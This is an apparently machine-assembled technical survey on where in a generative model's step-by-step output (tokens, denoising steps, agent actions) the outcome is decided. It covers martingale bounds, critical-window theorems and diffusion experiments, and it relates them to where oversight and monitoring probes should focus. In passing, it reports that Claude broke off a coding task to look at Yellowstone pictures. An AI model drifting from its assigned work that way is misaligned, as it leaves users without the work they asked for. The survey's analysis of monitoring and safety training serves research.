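# Where in a generation trajectory outcomes are decided, and where oversight should concentrate

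## How models generate in steps, and what it means for a step to decide the outcome

Generative models are programs trained on large collections of examples to produce new text, images or sequences of actions. Nearly all of them build an output in many small steps. A chatbot writes its reply one word fragment at a time, and an image generator turns random noise into a picture through a series of corrections. The process involves randomness, so the same request can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, or a refusal and then compliance. Several lines of research suggest that a few of the steps often largely determine the outcome. People who work on the safety of these systems therefore have to decide whether to spread checks and training constraints evenly over the process or put most of them at those few steps.

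A *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps that produces one output. For a language model, the steps are tokens (words or pieces of words). For an image generator, they are rounds of noise removal. For an agent, which is a language model that does tasks by running commands or using other software, they are actions. The *outcome class* is whichever category of the finished output an observer chooses to track. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) mentions cat or dog for pictures, right or wrong for mathematics, and safe or unsafe for attempts to get round a model's safety training. The choice of category affects which step decides the outcome. For example, a story's first sentence may determine that it is about a cat, but whether the cat survives may not be determined until the last.

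### Three kinds of generator

A standard language model uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a language model as a probability distribution over whole strings. Many current models write out some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they give an answer or take an action. This reasoning usually makes up most of the trajectory.

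Developers train diffusion models, which generate most synthetic images, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to real images and fitting the model to remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Some versions add a little fresh noise after each step, while others draw noise only at the start.

Masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, apply this idea to text, with blanks in place of noise. The prompt stays fixed and every position of the answer starts out blank. In each round, the model computes probabilities for all the blanks at once. The program then fills in some of them, commonly the ones where the model is most confident, as *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, and repeats the process with the remaining blanks. Filling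 several at once saves time, but *PIG* (2026) points out that the program then can't take each new word into account when it picks the next, as it could if it filled them one by one. For these models, "early" has to mean early in the order of generation, because the program may well fill in the last word of an answer first.

Li and colleagues treat diffusion and autoregressive generation as one procedure: gradually destroying a finished output, by adding noise or by deleting tokens from the right, and training a model to reverse the destruction. Because of their framework, a single definition of "deciding" can apply to both pictures and text.

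### The outcome probability

*Resampling* means cutting a trajectory after step t and letting the model continue from there many times. The fractions of continuations that end in each outcome class estimate the *outcome distribution* at step t. For a single class, such as "the answer is right", p_t is the probability of that class given the first t steps. Before the first step, this probability is p_0, which depends only on the prompt and the model. After the last step T, it is 0 or 1 because the finished output is either in the class or not.

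This quantity has several names. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, calls it the "success probability". Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call it the "potential" in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* and note that it resembles the value function in reinforcement learning. The Phi-4 report estimates it after each token of one GPT-4o solution to a mathematics problem, using 529 fresh continuations each time. The estimate starts at 0.31, rises steeply when the model happens to draw the word "negative", and drops a little later at an unlucky choice of token. Many other tokens in the solution were far less probable than "negative" but barely changed the estimate, so an improbable token is not necessarily decisive.

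A *decision point* is a step at which the outcome distribution changes sharply; papers also call it a forking, pivotal or critical token. A *critical window* is a narrow interval of steps in which some feature of the output goes from undecided to settled. *Commitment* is the state in which further generation almost never changes the outcome class. A decision point does not always lead to commitment. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution by the small model Qwen3-4B in which the chance of success falls from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The chance then recovers to 0.80 once the model writes "But wait" and corrects its arithmetic.

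### Why the total is fixed

Although p_t can jump about, it has no tendency to drift. If a model has a 20% chance of a right answer now, then the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how probable that token is, must average 20% as well, since the 20% already was an average over those continuations. In symbols:

E[p_{t+1} | first t steps] = p_t

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the property for a different quantity, the accumulated gap between the tokens a model draws and the probabilities it assigned to them. Its results therefore do not apply directly to p_t.

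Now look at the expected squared change at one step. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = E[p_{t+1}²] − 2E[p_{t+1} p_t] + E[p_t²]

By the martingale property the middle expectation, E[p_{t+1} p_t], equals E[p_t²]. What remains is E[p_{t+1}²] − E[p_t²]. Add this up over all steps and everything cancels except the two ends, E[p_T²] − p_0². Since p_T is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its expected value is p_0. Therefore

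sum over all steps of E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = p_0 − p_0² = p_0(1 − p_0)

The result is old, and the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. They illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 1/4. The first toss moves it to 1/2 or 0, a squared change of 1/16 either way. If the first toss is heads, the second moves the chance from 1/2 to 1 or 0, a squared change of 1/4. This happens half the time, so the expected total is 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16, which is 1/4 times 3/4. Any other procedure that starts from 1/4 and ends in certainty has the same expected total, however many steps it takes.

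So there is a fixed amount to decide, and "concentrated" can mean something exact: a few steps hold most of it. Take p_0 = 0.2, so that the total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Let one step raise the probability to 0.9 in a fifth of runs and lower it to 0.025 in the other four fifths. (The average is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2, as it must be.) The expected squared change at this step is

0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.175² = 0.098 + 0.0245 = 0.1225

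which is about 77% of 0.16. All the other steps together, be they ten or ten thousand, share the remaining 23%.

The 77% is also the average share of the climb from 0.2 to 1 that this step accounts for in runs that end in the outcome. Nine in ten of those runs passed through 0.9 and one in ten through 0.025, so their average after the step is 0.8125, a rise of 0.6125 out of the 0.8 needed. The two figures always agree. This agreement also helps interpret a theoretical result from Bachmann and colleagues. They prove that, among reasoning traces that end in the correct answer, p_t rises on average with every token, and they take this to reflect an accumulation of evidence. But the chance of winning a game of coin tosses also rises on average with every toss if we count only the games that were won.

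The measure's fixed total is an average over runs, so a single run can exceed it. In the coin example, heads followed by tails gives 5/16. With more than two outcome classes, one adds up the squared changes over all of them. Squaring counts one jump of 0.5 as ten times as much as ten steps of 0.05 in the same direction. Absolute changes have no fixed total, because a probability that moves up and down in tiny steps can cover any distance before it settles. Augenblick and Rabin show that one can instead use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each event, averaged under the first distribution. The fixed total is then the entropy of the starting distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty.

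### When there is little left to decide

If p_0 is close to 0 or 1, the total is close to 0, because the prompt and the model's weights have almost entirely determined the outcome before generation starts. The Phi-4 team therefore searched for decisive tokens only in questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Ko and colleagues found no sharp drops in 30 failed attempts at competition problems by a very small model, whose estimated chance of success never reached 0.05. Developers can also fix the outcome early by removing randomness from the process. A language model that always takes its most probable token has p_0 equal to 0 or 1, and an image generator that draws noise only once fixes its result with that draw.

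A rare outcome can have a decision point even though its total is small. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, the total is only about 0.001 because runs seldom differ, and an average over ordinary runs will look flat. Yet in each bad run, the probability of misbehavior must still climb from 0.001 to 1, and it may well do so in one step.

### Noise that looks like a decision

Researchers can only estimate p_t from a limited number of continuations, and the sampling error can be much larger than the changes they want to measure. If p_t stayed at 0.5 for 300 tokens, and each estimate used 64 continuations, the squared changes between estimates would add up to about 2.3 from sampling error alone. The true squared changes over a full generation starting at p_0 = 0.5 add up to 0.25 on average.

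The martingale property can be used to check published results. Ko and colleagues estimated the chance of success from 64 continuations per token and flagged a "cliff token" wherever the estimate dropped by more than 0.1 plus a statistical margin, in practice at least 0.18. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the flagged tokens were ones the model had a more than 99% chance of writing. Such a token can't lower the true value by more than 0.01, because the value before it is an average that already gives this token over 99% of the weight. These flagged drops are almost certainly noise. Their number is not surprising, because the rule would flag roughly three tokens in a thousand even if the true value stayed at 0.5, and Ko and colleagues applied it to every token of 1,610 solutions.

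Some sharp changes remain even with better measurement. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew up to 1,000 continuations at each position. Most of the fluctuation disappeared at the rate expected from sampling error, leaving long flat stretches with a few abrupt changes between them.

### Four measures that can point to different steps

A step's share of the variation describes what happens when the model runs as usual, which can differ greatly from the effect of *forcing* a different step. For example, suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success before a step where it writes one token 99.9% of the time, and the only alternative leads to certain failure. Under ordinary sampling, this step holds less than 1% of the variation because the alternative is so rare, but forcing the alternative lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0. Bachmann and colleagues found that forced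 text can also raise the chance of success. They gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, and as little as 20% of it let the weaker models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Without that text, those models had a p_0 near zero and hence no decisive steps to find. *Steering*, which means changing a trajectory during generation (through guidance, edits to the model's internal activations, or replacement of text), depends on the effects of forced changes, which the ordinary share is a poor guide to.

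Researchers also measure where training changed the model most, by computing the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after training at each position. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Re and colleagues note, developers penalise the model for its KL divergence from a reference model to keep the two close. A large divergence at some position need not affect the outcome. For example, training a model to open every reply with a greeting would greatly change its first-token probabilities without changing whether its answers are correct. In terms of this measure, *shallow alignment* is safety training that changes the output distribution mostly in the first few tokens of a response.

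Another relevant point in a trajectory is where an observer can read the outcome from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect some property from those numbers. Probes matter for *monitoring*, in which a person or a second program watches a trajectory for signs of trouble. In a language model, the activations follow entirely from the weights and the text so far, so no probe can forecast the outcome of a run better than p_t does. When p_t is 0.5, half of the continuations will go the other way whatever the probe predicts. A probe can do worse than p_t if the outcome is settled but the activations encode it in a form the probe misses. A probe can also score well just by recognising hard prompts. If a data set mixes easy and hard prompts, such a probe will predict failure before the first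 token, but this doesn't show where in a given run the outcome was decided.

In *answer forcing*, a researcher stops a model in the middle of its reasoning and makes it answer immediately. This shows what the model would answer at that point, whereas p_t concerns the answer it would reach after its full reasoning.

### Concentrated, early, predictable

Even with one measure fixed, three claims about decisions remain separate: that they fall in few steps, that those steps come early, and that their position can be known in advance. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a candidate will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day carries the same small risk of one. His chance of winning rises slightly with each day that passes without a gaffe and falls to zero on the day he makes one. In a losing campaign, the decision falls on a single day, but that day need not come early, and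 nobody can predict it. An analyst who averaged the squared changes in the chance of winning for each day across many campaigns would find them spread over the whole calendar, and might conclude that no day was decisive. Averaging across generation trajectories at each position can lead to the same mistake.

Ko and colleagues describe a similar case in text. Llama-3.1-8B was asked to factorise 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged. Most continuations from that point ended in a wrong answer. Nobody could have predicted before the run at which token the error would occur.

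We can sometimes predict how much each step will matter even when no single step matters much. For example, if a program tosses a coin 1,001 times and reports the majority, we can calculate beforehand how much each toss will matter on average. The first half of the tosses accounts for a third of the variation in the outcome, and the second half accounts for two thirds. The last toss accounts for more than any other, but still only about 2.5%.

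*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether the outcome distribution shifts evenly or in a few steps, and when the model commits to an answer. It counts a model as committed from the point where a single answer keeps at least 80% of the probability until the end. The study resampled the reasoning of sixteen language models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. Commitment times varied more between individual traces from the same model and question set than between models or between question sets. This within-group variation makes up about 64% of the total variance the paper reports. Someone who knows only the model and the type of task would therefore be poor at predicting when a given run will commit. It is hard to say how poor, because the study has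 only one trace per question. Part of the 64% may reflect differences between questions, which a monitor could see in advance, and part is sampling error from using only 16 continuations.

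## Mathematical explanations of why outcomes can be settled in a narrow window

A diffusion model removes noise gradually, and one token is a small part of a text, so it isn't obvious why the chance of an outcome would change sharply. Li and colleagues give the most general explanation, which treats generation as destruction in reverse. As the damage grows, the traces that distinguish two kinds of output may disappear over a short stretch, in which case the choice between them is settled over that same stretch during generation.

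### Erasing and regenerating

The theory requires that each further stage of damage depend only on the current damaged state. Adding noise to a picture and deleting tokens from the right both satisfy this. Time t measures the amount of damage, so a large t corresponds to an early point in generation.

Li and colleagues then sort the possible outputs into sub-populations, such as right and wrong answers. Each sub-population has a weight, which is the probability that the model produces an output from it, and the model's whole distribution is the weighted sum of the sub-populations' distributions. The central experiment partly erases a sample and regenerates it. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, gives an example in which the model regenerates pictures of brown cats that have been damaged for a time T. After light damage it restores brown cats,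 and after complete damage it produces any picture at all. In between, there may be a range of T for which it produces cats of every colour but hardly any other animal. At that stage, a model generating a brown cat has settled on a cat but not yet on the colour.

To make this exact, Li and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a small tolerance ε, they define two times:

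- T_end is the smallest t at which damaged brown cats and damaged cats of all colours are within ε of each other.
- T_start is the largest t at which damaged cats and damaged non-cats are still at least 1 − ε² apart.

The names follow the order of generation, in which t runs downwards. Theorem 2 states that for every T between T_end and T_start, the regenerated pictures differ from the model's ordinary cats by a total variation distance of at most

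ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the weight of all non-cats divided by the weight of cats.

The proof compares the experiment with an imaginary one that starts from cats of every colour. Because T is at least T_end, the two sets of starting pictures are within ε of each other after the damage. Applying the same regeneration to both can't increase that distance, so this comparison adds at most ε to the error. The remaining error comes from damaged cats of every colour that the model regenerates as something other than ordinary cats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of this depends on how much damaged cats and damaged non-cats overlap and on how common non-cats are. Because T is at most T_start, the overlap is tiny, and this part adds at most max(1, W) · ε/√2.

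The factor W weakens the theorem for rare outcomes. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, W is 999 for the group of bad runs. For the bound to be 0.05, ε has to be about 0.00007, and the two damaged groups have to be within five billionths of complete separation. These requirements are so strict partly because of slack in the proof, but the partial output still has to supply enough evidence to overcome prior odds of 999 to 1.

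The interval in Theorem 2 is a plateau, where regeneration keeps giving the same mix. Li and colleagues formally define a critical window as the gap between two plateaus. It runs from T_after, the most damage from which the model still regenerates the smaller group, to T_before, the least damage after which it regenerates the larger one. They emphasize in the published abstract that the theory makes "very few distributional assumptions", but a theorem this general does not guarantee a narrow gap, and whether the gap is narrow depends on the particular case.

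The experiment also measures the expected squared change in outcome probability at each step, which sums to p_0(1 − p_0) over the whole generation. Let p be the probability that a continuation of a given damaged output belongs to some class. The original and the regenerated output are two independent continuations of the damaged output, so both belong to the class with probability p². Among originals in the class, the fraction whose regenerated output is also in the class is therefore E[p²]/p_0. This fraction rises from p_0 to 1 over the course of generation, and its rise at each step is the expected squared change in p at that step, divided by p_0.

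### Two clusters

Suppose the outputs form two equally likely round clusters in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with a spread of 1 in every direction. Standard noising for a time t multiplies the centres by e^(−t) and adds just enough noise to keep the spread at 1. Each centre is then a distance ‖μ‖e^(−t) from the midpoint. A noised output still shows which cluster it came from when this distance is much larger than 1, but not when it is much smaller. The distance equals 1 at t = ln ‖μ‖.

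Li and colleagues prove that the critical window lies between ln ‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²)) and ln ‖μ‖ + ln 2 + ln(1/ε). With ε = 0.1, it runs from 1.4 below ln ‖μ‖ to 3.0 above. These bounds don't depend on the dimension d, because directions at right angles to μ carry no information about the cluster.

These bounds are loose. In this example one can compute the outcome probability exactly, and 80% of its expected squared change occurs between times ln ‖μ‖ + 1.1 and ln ‖μ‖ − 0.6. Moving the clusters further apart shifts this window of 1.7 time units earlier in generation without widening it.

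Whether 1.7 units is narrow depends on how time is measured. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) compares this process with a popular alternative that adds noise without shrinking the picture and uses the noise level as time. Measured that way, the same window runs from about half of ‖μ‖ to three times ‖μ‖, so it widens in proportion to ‖μ‖. Handke and colleagues call the practical significance of this difference unclear. The number of steps inside a window does depend partly on how a developer spaces them.

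### Windows in text

In the simplest case for text, two modes of writing agree up to some token and become almost completely distinct within the next k tokens, which form the critical window. Li and colleagues apply this to refusals, whose first words differ from those of a compliant reply, and to a demonstration in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, broke off from coding to look at pictures of Yellowstone. This simple case describes such switches but doesn't explain them, because both k and the position of the window are assumptions.

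In their model of problem solving, a solution is a random walk that succeeds if it reaches +A and fails if it reaches −A. Each step goes up with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode. A single step gives little evidence about the mode. The drift takes on the order of 1/Δ² steps to stand out from the randomness, so the window has a width of order 1/Δ², however long the text is. For Δ = 0.05 and equally likely modes, 80% of the expected squared change in the probability of the strong mode falls roughly between steps 11 and 340. That range is a small part of a solution with 50,000 steps and nearly all of one with 400. In both cases, no single step accounts for much of the expected squared change.

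This window comes early in a long text only because each run keeps one mode throughout and every step gives a little evidence about which one. The majority vote of 1,001 coin tosses has no such modes, and most of its variation comes in the second half of the tosses.

Masked diffusion gives a different result. Suppose a model can write only two texts, equally likely, which differ at h positions, and it fills in the blanks in random order. In every run, the text is settled when the model fills the first of these h positions. With h = 100, this almost always happens in the first 5% of the process, and Li and colleagues show that the window shrinks in proportion to 1/h. With h = 1, the decisive position is equally likely to come up at any point, so the formal window covers nearly the whole process, even though a single step still settles the text in each run. As with the election gaffe, the formal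 window doesn't show this because it describes the average over runs.

### Trees of windows

One trajectory can pass through several windows, which might settle first whether the output is an animal or a vehicle, then whether it is a cat or a dog, then whether it is brown or white. Li and colleagues represent this as a tree whose root contains all sub-populations. Each branching divides a group into smaller ones, and a path from the root to a leaf corresponds to a series of windows. In a fill-in-the-blanks test on a small Llama model, the return rate jumped at the points where the tree placed the windows.

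For images, the tree depends on the distances between clusters. Li and Chen proved an earlier version of the theorem for mixtures of single-peaked clusters whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's, with an error bound that worsened as the dimension grew. The plateau for a group of clusters begins near the logarithm of the largest distance inside the group and ends near the logarithm of the smallest distance to any cluster outside it. Noise shrinks all distances by the same factor, so two choices have separate windows only if their distances differ enough. The 1.7 time units above correspond to a factor of about 5.5 in distance. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has d = 196,608 and √d ≈ 443, so distances between 1 and √d leave room for three or four such windows.

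Deleting text from the right removes one token at a time, and each token can involve a separate choice, so the tree of choices can have as many levels as the text has tokens. Li and colleagues speculate that this could let autoregressive models learn more complex hierarchies than diffusion models. They also show that choosing the order in which positions are masked can produce any order of decisions. A left-to-right model and a masked diffusion model could therefore generate the same texts with the same probabilities but make their choices in a different order.

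### Phase transitions

Earlier explanations came from statistical physics, which studies abrupt changes in systems with very many interacting parts. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) compares generation to a magnet as it cools. The hot magnet has no overall direction but takes one on when cold, even though the laws of physics favour none. In the paper's simplest example, the data consist of two points, −1 and 1. Early in generation, the average motion pulls every trajectory back towards 0. Once the surviving fraction θ of the original signal exceeds √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, the average motion instead pushes trajectories away from 0, towards one of the two points. Raya and Ambrogioni conclude that the choice of point depends almost exclusively on random fluctuations around that moment, because the pull towards 0 cancels earlier fluctuations.

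The claim that outcomes are settled in a narrow window is overstated for two points on a line. An exact calculation shows that about 44% of the expected squared change in the outcome probability happens before θ reaches 0.64, and the middle 80% happens between θ = 0.31 and θ = 0.88. So stability can change sharply while the outcome is decided gradually. The decision takes up a small part of the process only when the clusters are far apart compared with their spread, because a long stretch of generation then follows it.

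Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, analyse widely separated clusters in high dimension. They assume a very large training set, a model that has learned the noised training data exactly, and two classes that show up as one dominant direction of variation in the data. If the variance in that direction is Λ, the model picks a class around the time

t_S = ½ ln Λ

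which they call the *speciation* time. For the two clusters above, Λ is roughly ‖μ‖², so this agrees with the ln ‖μ‖ of Li and colleagues. Biroli and colleagues also cloned trajectories: they stopped the process at time t, continued it twice with independent noise, and counted how often both copies ended in the same class. The agreement climbs from 1/2 to 1 and is about 0.775 at t_S. This means that 55% of the total squared change has occurred by then, so t_S marks the middle of the decision and not its completion.

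An engineer can measure Λ on the training data, so this is the closest the theory comes to giving the window's position in advance. The claim that the transition becomes abrupt needs qualification, because the width stays constant while t_S grows only slowly, like ½ ln d. For the 256-by-256 picture, ½ ln d is 6.1, and the width of 1.7 units is still more than a quarter of that.

Biroli and colleagues also predict a later *collapse*, in which the trajectory falls onto one training image. This prediction assumes that the model learns perfectly from the training set. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) notes that speciation doesn't depend on this assumption, and that trained models can avoid collapse through early stopping or enough data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives both transitions for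 data made of discrete symbols.

Causin and Marta (2026) dispute the comparison with a magnet because it requires a perfect balance between the classes. In *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, they prove that without exact symmetry, a new peak generally appears beside the existing one in the noised distribution, rather than the existing peak splitting in two. They confirmed this on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and got the symmetric split only after making the data artificially symmetric. They also show that small errors in a trained model shift the transition only through their component along one critical direction. If this carries over to deliberate changes, steering near a transition would have to push in that direction to have much effect.

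It is also unclear which moment should be called the "speciation time". In the example with the points −1 and 1, the average motion starts to push trajectories away from 0 at θ = 0.64, but the distribution develops two peaks only at θ = 0.71. Causin and Marta show that the sampling method and the noise schedule affect when the push starts, but not when the two peaks appear. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) distinguishes three such times for two points. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) separates definitions based on a trajectory's commitment to a class from those based on the shape of the distribution. Commitment is what matters for oversight, and the outcome probability measures it directly.

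### Classes built from parts

Clusters are a crude model of pictures, in which a class consists of parts and the parts consist of smaller features. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) studies artificial data with this structure. A class symbol expands into s symbols, each of those into s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol comes from an alphabet of v symbols and has m possible expansions, picked at random when the data set is defined. Only a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all combinations of s symbols are valid.

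For such data, one can compute the best possible reconstruction exactly. The calculation starts with the degree of belief that noise leaves in the correct value of each bottom symbol, and passes these beliefs up the tree. If sf is less than 1, valid combinations are so rare that a symbol's neighbours can correct its errors, provided there aren't too many errors. In the paper's case of v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, sf is 0.5, and the paper's simplified formula gives a threshold belief of about 0.29. Starting from 0.35 at the bottom, the belief grows at each level and reaches 0.97 for the class after ten levels. Starting from 0.25, it shrinks to about 0.03, which is chance among 32 classes. A small difference in noise therefore decides whether the class survives, and more levels make the transition sharper. If sf is greater than 1, even slight damage spreads upwards, and in a deep tree the class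 is lost.

By contrast, the chance of recovering a small feature (a bottom symbol) changes smoothly with the noise, and some of the original symbols can survive after the class has changed. Sclocchi and colleagues also report this in images, such as a wolf whose eyes, nose and ears resemble those of the leopard it replaced. Models that treat data as simple clusters can't reproduce this. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) adds that theories without a hierarchy miss a length scale that grows at the transition, meaning that larger and larger regions of the output change together.

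### Where a window can fall, and when there is none

Li and colleagues point out that T_end can be larger than T_start, which makes the interval in Theorem 2 empty. Suppose a feature comes in light, medium and dark, and the three clusters are equally spaced on a line. By the time noise has hidden the difference between light and medium, it has also hidden the difference between medium and dark. So there is no stage at which a model has ruled out dark but not yet chosen between the other two.

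The result also depends on how an observer divides up the outputs. Theorem 2 applies to any division, including whether a text has an even number of tokens, which can remain undecided until the last token. Some of the physics theories are stricter. Handke and colleagues adopt a framework by Achilli and others (2026) in which groups of outputs count as classes only if a good classifier could still identify them after a small amount of noise is added. The framework does, however, cover classes that have the same average but differ in how their parts vary together.

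None of these theories implies that windows come early. The modes in the first text example can separate at the first token or the last. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, study a case where the number of possible outputs determines the window's position. Their model can produce e^(κd) random strings of d bits, and the outcome is the exact string. Each bit that a masked diffusion model fills in rules out about half of the remaining strings, so only one is left after about κd/ln 2 bits. This happens 29% of the way through generation with κ = 0.2 and 87% of the way through with κ = 0.6.

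This window narrows as 1/d for masked diffusion and as 1/√d for versions that use Gaussian noise or replace tokens at random. Chen and Wang prove that the narrower window is harder to exploit. Outside the window, a slightly inaccurate model may give no useful information about which strings are possible, so in the worst case a masked diffusion model needs roughly d evaluations to produce a correct sample, while the other versions need only about √d.

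## Noising and denoising experiments on image diffusion models

Sclocchi and colleagues tested their theory with the erase-and-regenerate procedure described above. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and added noise for t out of 1,000 steps. The diffusion model received no class label, so it had to infer whatever the noise had erased from what remained. They then ran the original and regenerated images through an image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. The classifier's first layers respond to edges and textures, and its last layer outputs a score for each class.

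### What survives the noise

The similarity of the class scores drops sharply around t = 500. The similarity in the first layers declines gradually, and beyond t = 500 these layers match the original better than any others. This agrees with the example of the wolf that kept a leopard's features. It contradicts the 2020 paper that introduced this kind of test, which concluded that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

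By t = 500, half of the noising steps have done much more than half of the damage. This model's noise schedule has shrunk the original pixel values to about 28% of their strength and added enough noise to obscure them. Noising and generation run in opposite directions, so descriptions of timing can mislead. EPFL's *A hidden hierarchy in AI image generation*, a press article on the study, places fine details at "early stages", which is true of noising, but fine details come last during generation.

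The location of the transition depends somewhat on the measure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) regenerated 344 images 128 times each and found that changes became linked across the whole image at 60–70% of the noise time, or 30–40% of the way through generation.

In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) noised and denoised 20 ImageNet photographs up to 100 times in a row. With 10% of the noise time per round, textures and edges changed quickly, while the deeper features that carry the class stayed close to the original for much longer. With 80%, the deep features changed slightly faster than the shallow ones, though little of either remained. A nearly finished picture therefore keeps its class even through many small disturbances. Kang and colleagues explain this using artificial data in which the valid outputs form separate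 groups, and small changes can't lead from one group to another.

### Restarting from a saved state

In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) saved the model's intermediate states while it generated a picture, rather than noising the finished picture. They resampled from each state to estimate p_t for a feature of that picture. For a picture of a horse from a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the estimate rose rapidly between 35% and 50% of the way through generation.

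They also tested Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, with the prompt "A woman sitting on a unique chair beside a vase". Features such as a white blouse instead of a dark one appeared at different times, each usually within a short interval. With 60 restarts per step, the sampling error is around 6 percentage points when p_t is near one half, so these curves can show a large climb but are too noisy to show a small jump.

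The same paper traces the influence of individual training images on each step. While the shape was forming, one photograph of a red car on grass pushed the model towards its final picture, a red car on a grey background. Later, the photograph pushed the model away from that picture, possibly because of the background. Influence scores from steps at least 500 apart (out of 1,000) were nearly uncorrelated, which suggests that these steps determine different aspects of the image.

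Li and Chen expect re-noising to place the windows later in generation than restarting from saved states does, because the added noise can change features. The two methods should agree on average if the model reverses the noising exactly and draws fresh noise at every step, though they can still differ for a single picture. Only re-noising works for a sampler that draws its randomness once at the start.

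### Text-to-image and video models

Li and Chen applied the procedure to 250 pictures of cars generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to label each car's background, size and colour intensity. Agreement with the original background fell by 25 percentage points over 10 of the 500 steps. During generation, the background and size came before the colour.

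Work on newer models relies mostly on the model's prediction of the finished image, which is available at every step. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) measured how well this prediction matched the prompt. The match improved steeply during the first 10–20% of the run and then levelled off, and at that point the prediction already showed the main layout.

The running guess can be a poor guide to what is still undecided. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) examined the first guesses of two models that each receive the desired class as an input. For both models, the class label largely determined the class before generation began. Yet a classifier recognised that class in 99.8% of first guesses from the model that works on abstract image features, and in 0.1%, the rate expected from chance, from the model that works on pixels. The pixel model's first guess is a blurred average of all pictures in the class,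 which the classifier can't recognise.

Internal activations can be more informative than the model's guess at the final image. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicted the layout surprisingly well from activations at the first step, when the guess still showed nothing recognisable. Interventions on the activations could change the composition early in the run and the style in the middle, by which point the composition was largely final.

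Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava (2025), in *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps*, worked backwards from 76 existing videos to the noise that would produce them. They then regenerated each video, switching during a chosen range of steps to a prompt that named a different subject but described the same motion. Using the new prompt from the start changed the motion as well, but introducing it only later could change the subject while keeping the original motion.

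| Feature | Model | Method | Share of generation completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class (1,000 options) | ImageNet model without labels | Noising and denoising | about 50% | Sclocchi and colleagues |
| "Horse" | CIFAR-10 model | Restarts from saved states | 35–50% | Georgiev and colleagues |
| Background of a car picture | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noising and denoising | 2–4% | Li and Chen |
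| Size of the car | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noising and denoising | 2–6% | Li and Chen |
| Colour intensity of the car | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noising and denoising | 6–10% | Li and Chen |
| Layout | SD3.5-Large; Qwen-Image-2512; FLUX.2-dev | Running guess | 11%; 14%; 21% | Yu and Lu |
| Motion | ModelScope, Latte, CogVideoX | Prompt swapped partway | 10–30% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Some of this spread comes from how developers distribute the steps over noise levels, and some from the prompt. Without a prompt, generation has to determine which of 1,000 classes the image belongs to, whereas a prompt for a car fixes the class from the start. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) places motion planning in the first 10% of the steps. Early mistakes can be hard to repair. In *Frame Guidance* (2025), a method for controlling chosen frames of a video, guidance applied only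 after the early steps changed the chosen frame but left the overall layout wrong.

Late steps still matter for small features. When Sclocchi and colleagues added a little noise to leopard images and regenerated them, details such as the eyes changed. A viewer may need details this small to recognise a person or read a sign, so those outcomes could remain open long after the class and layout are final. None of these experiments measured when those outcomes are decided.

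### Guidance within a limited interval

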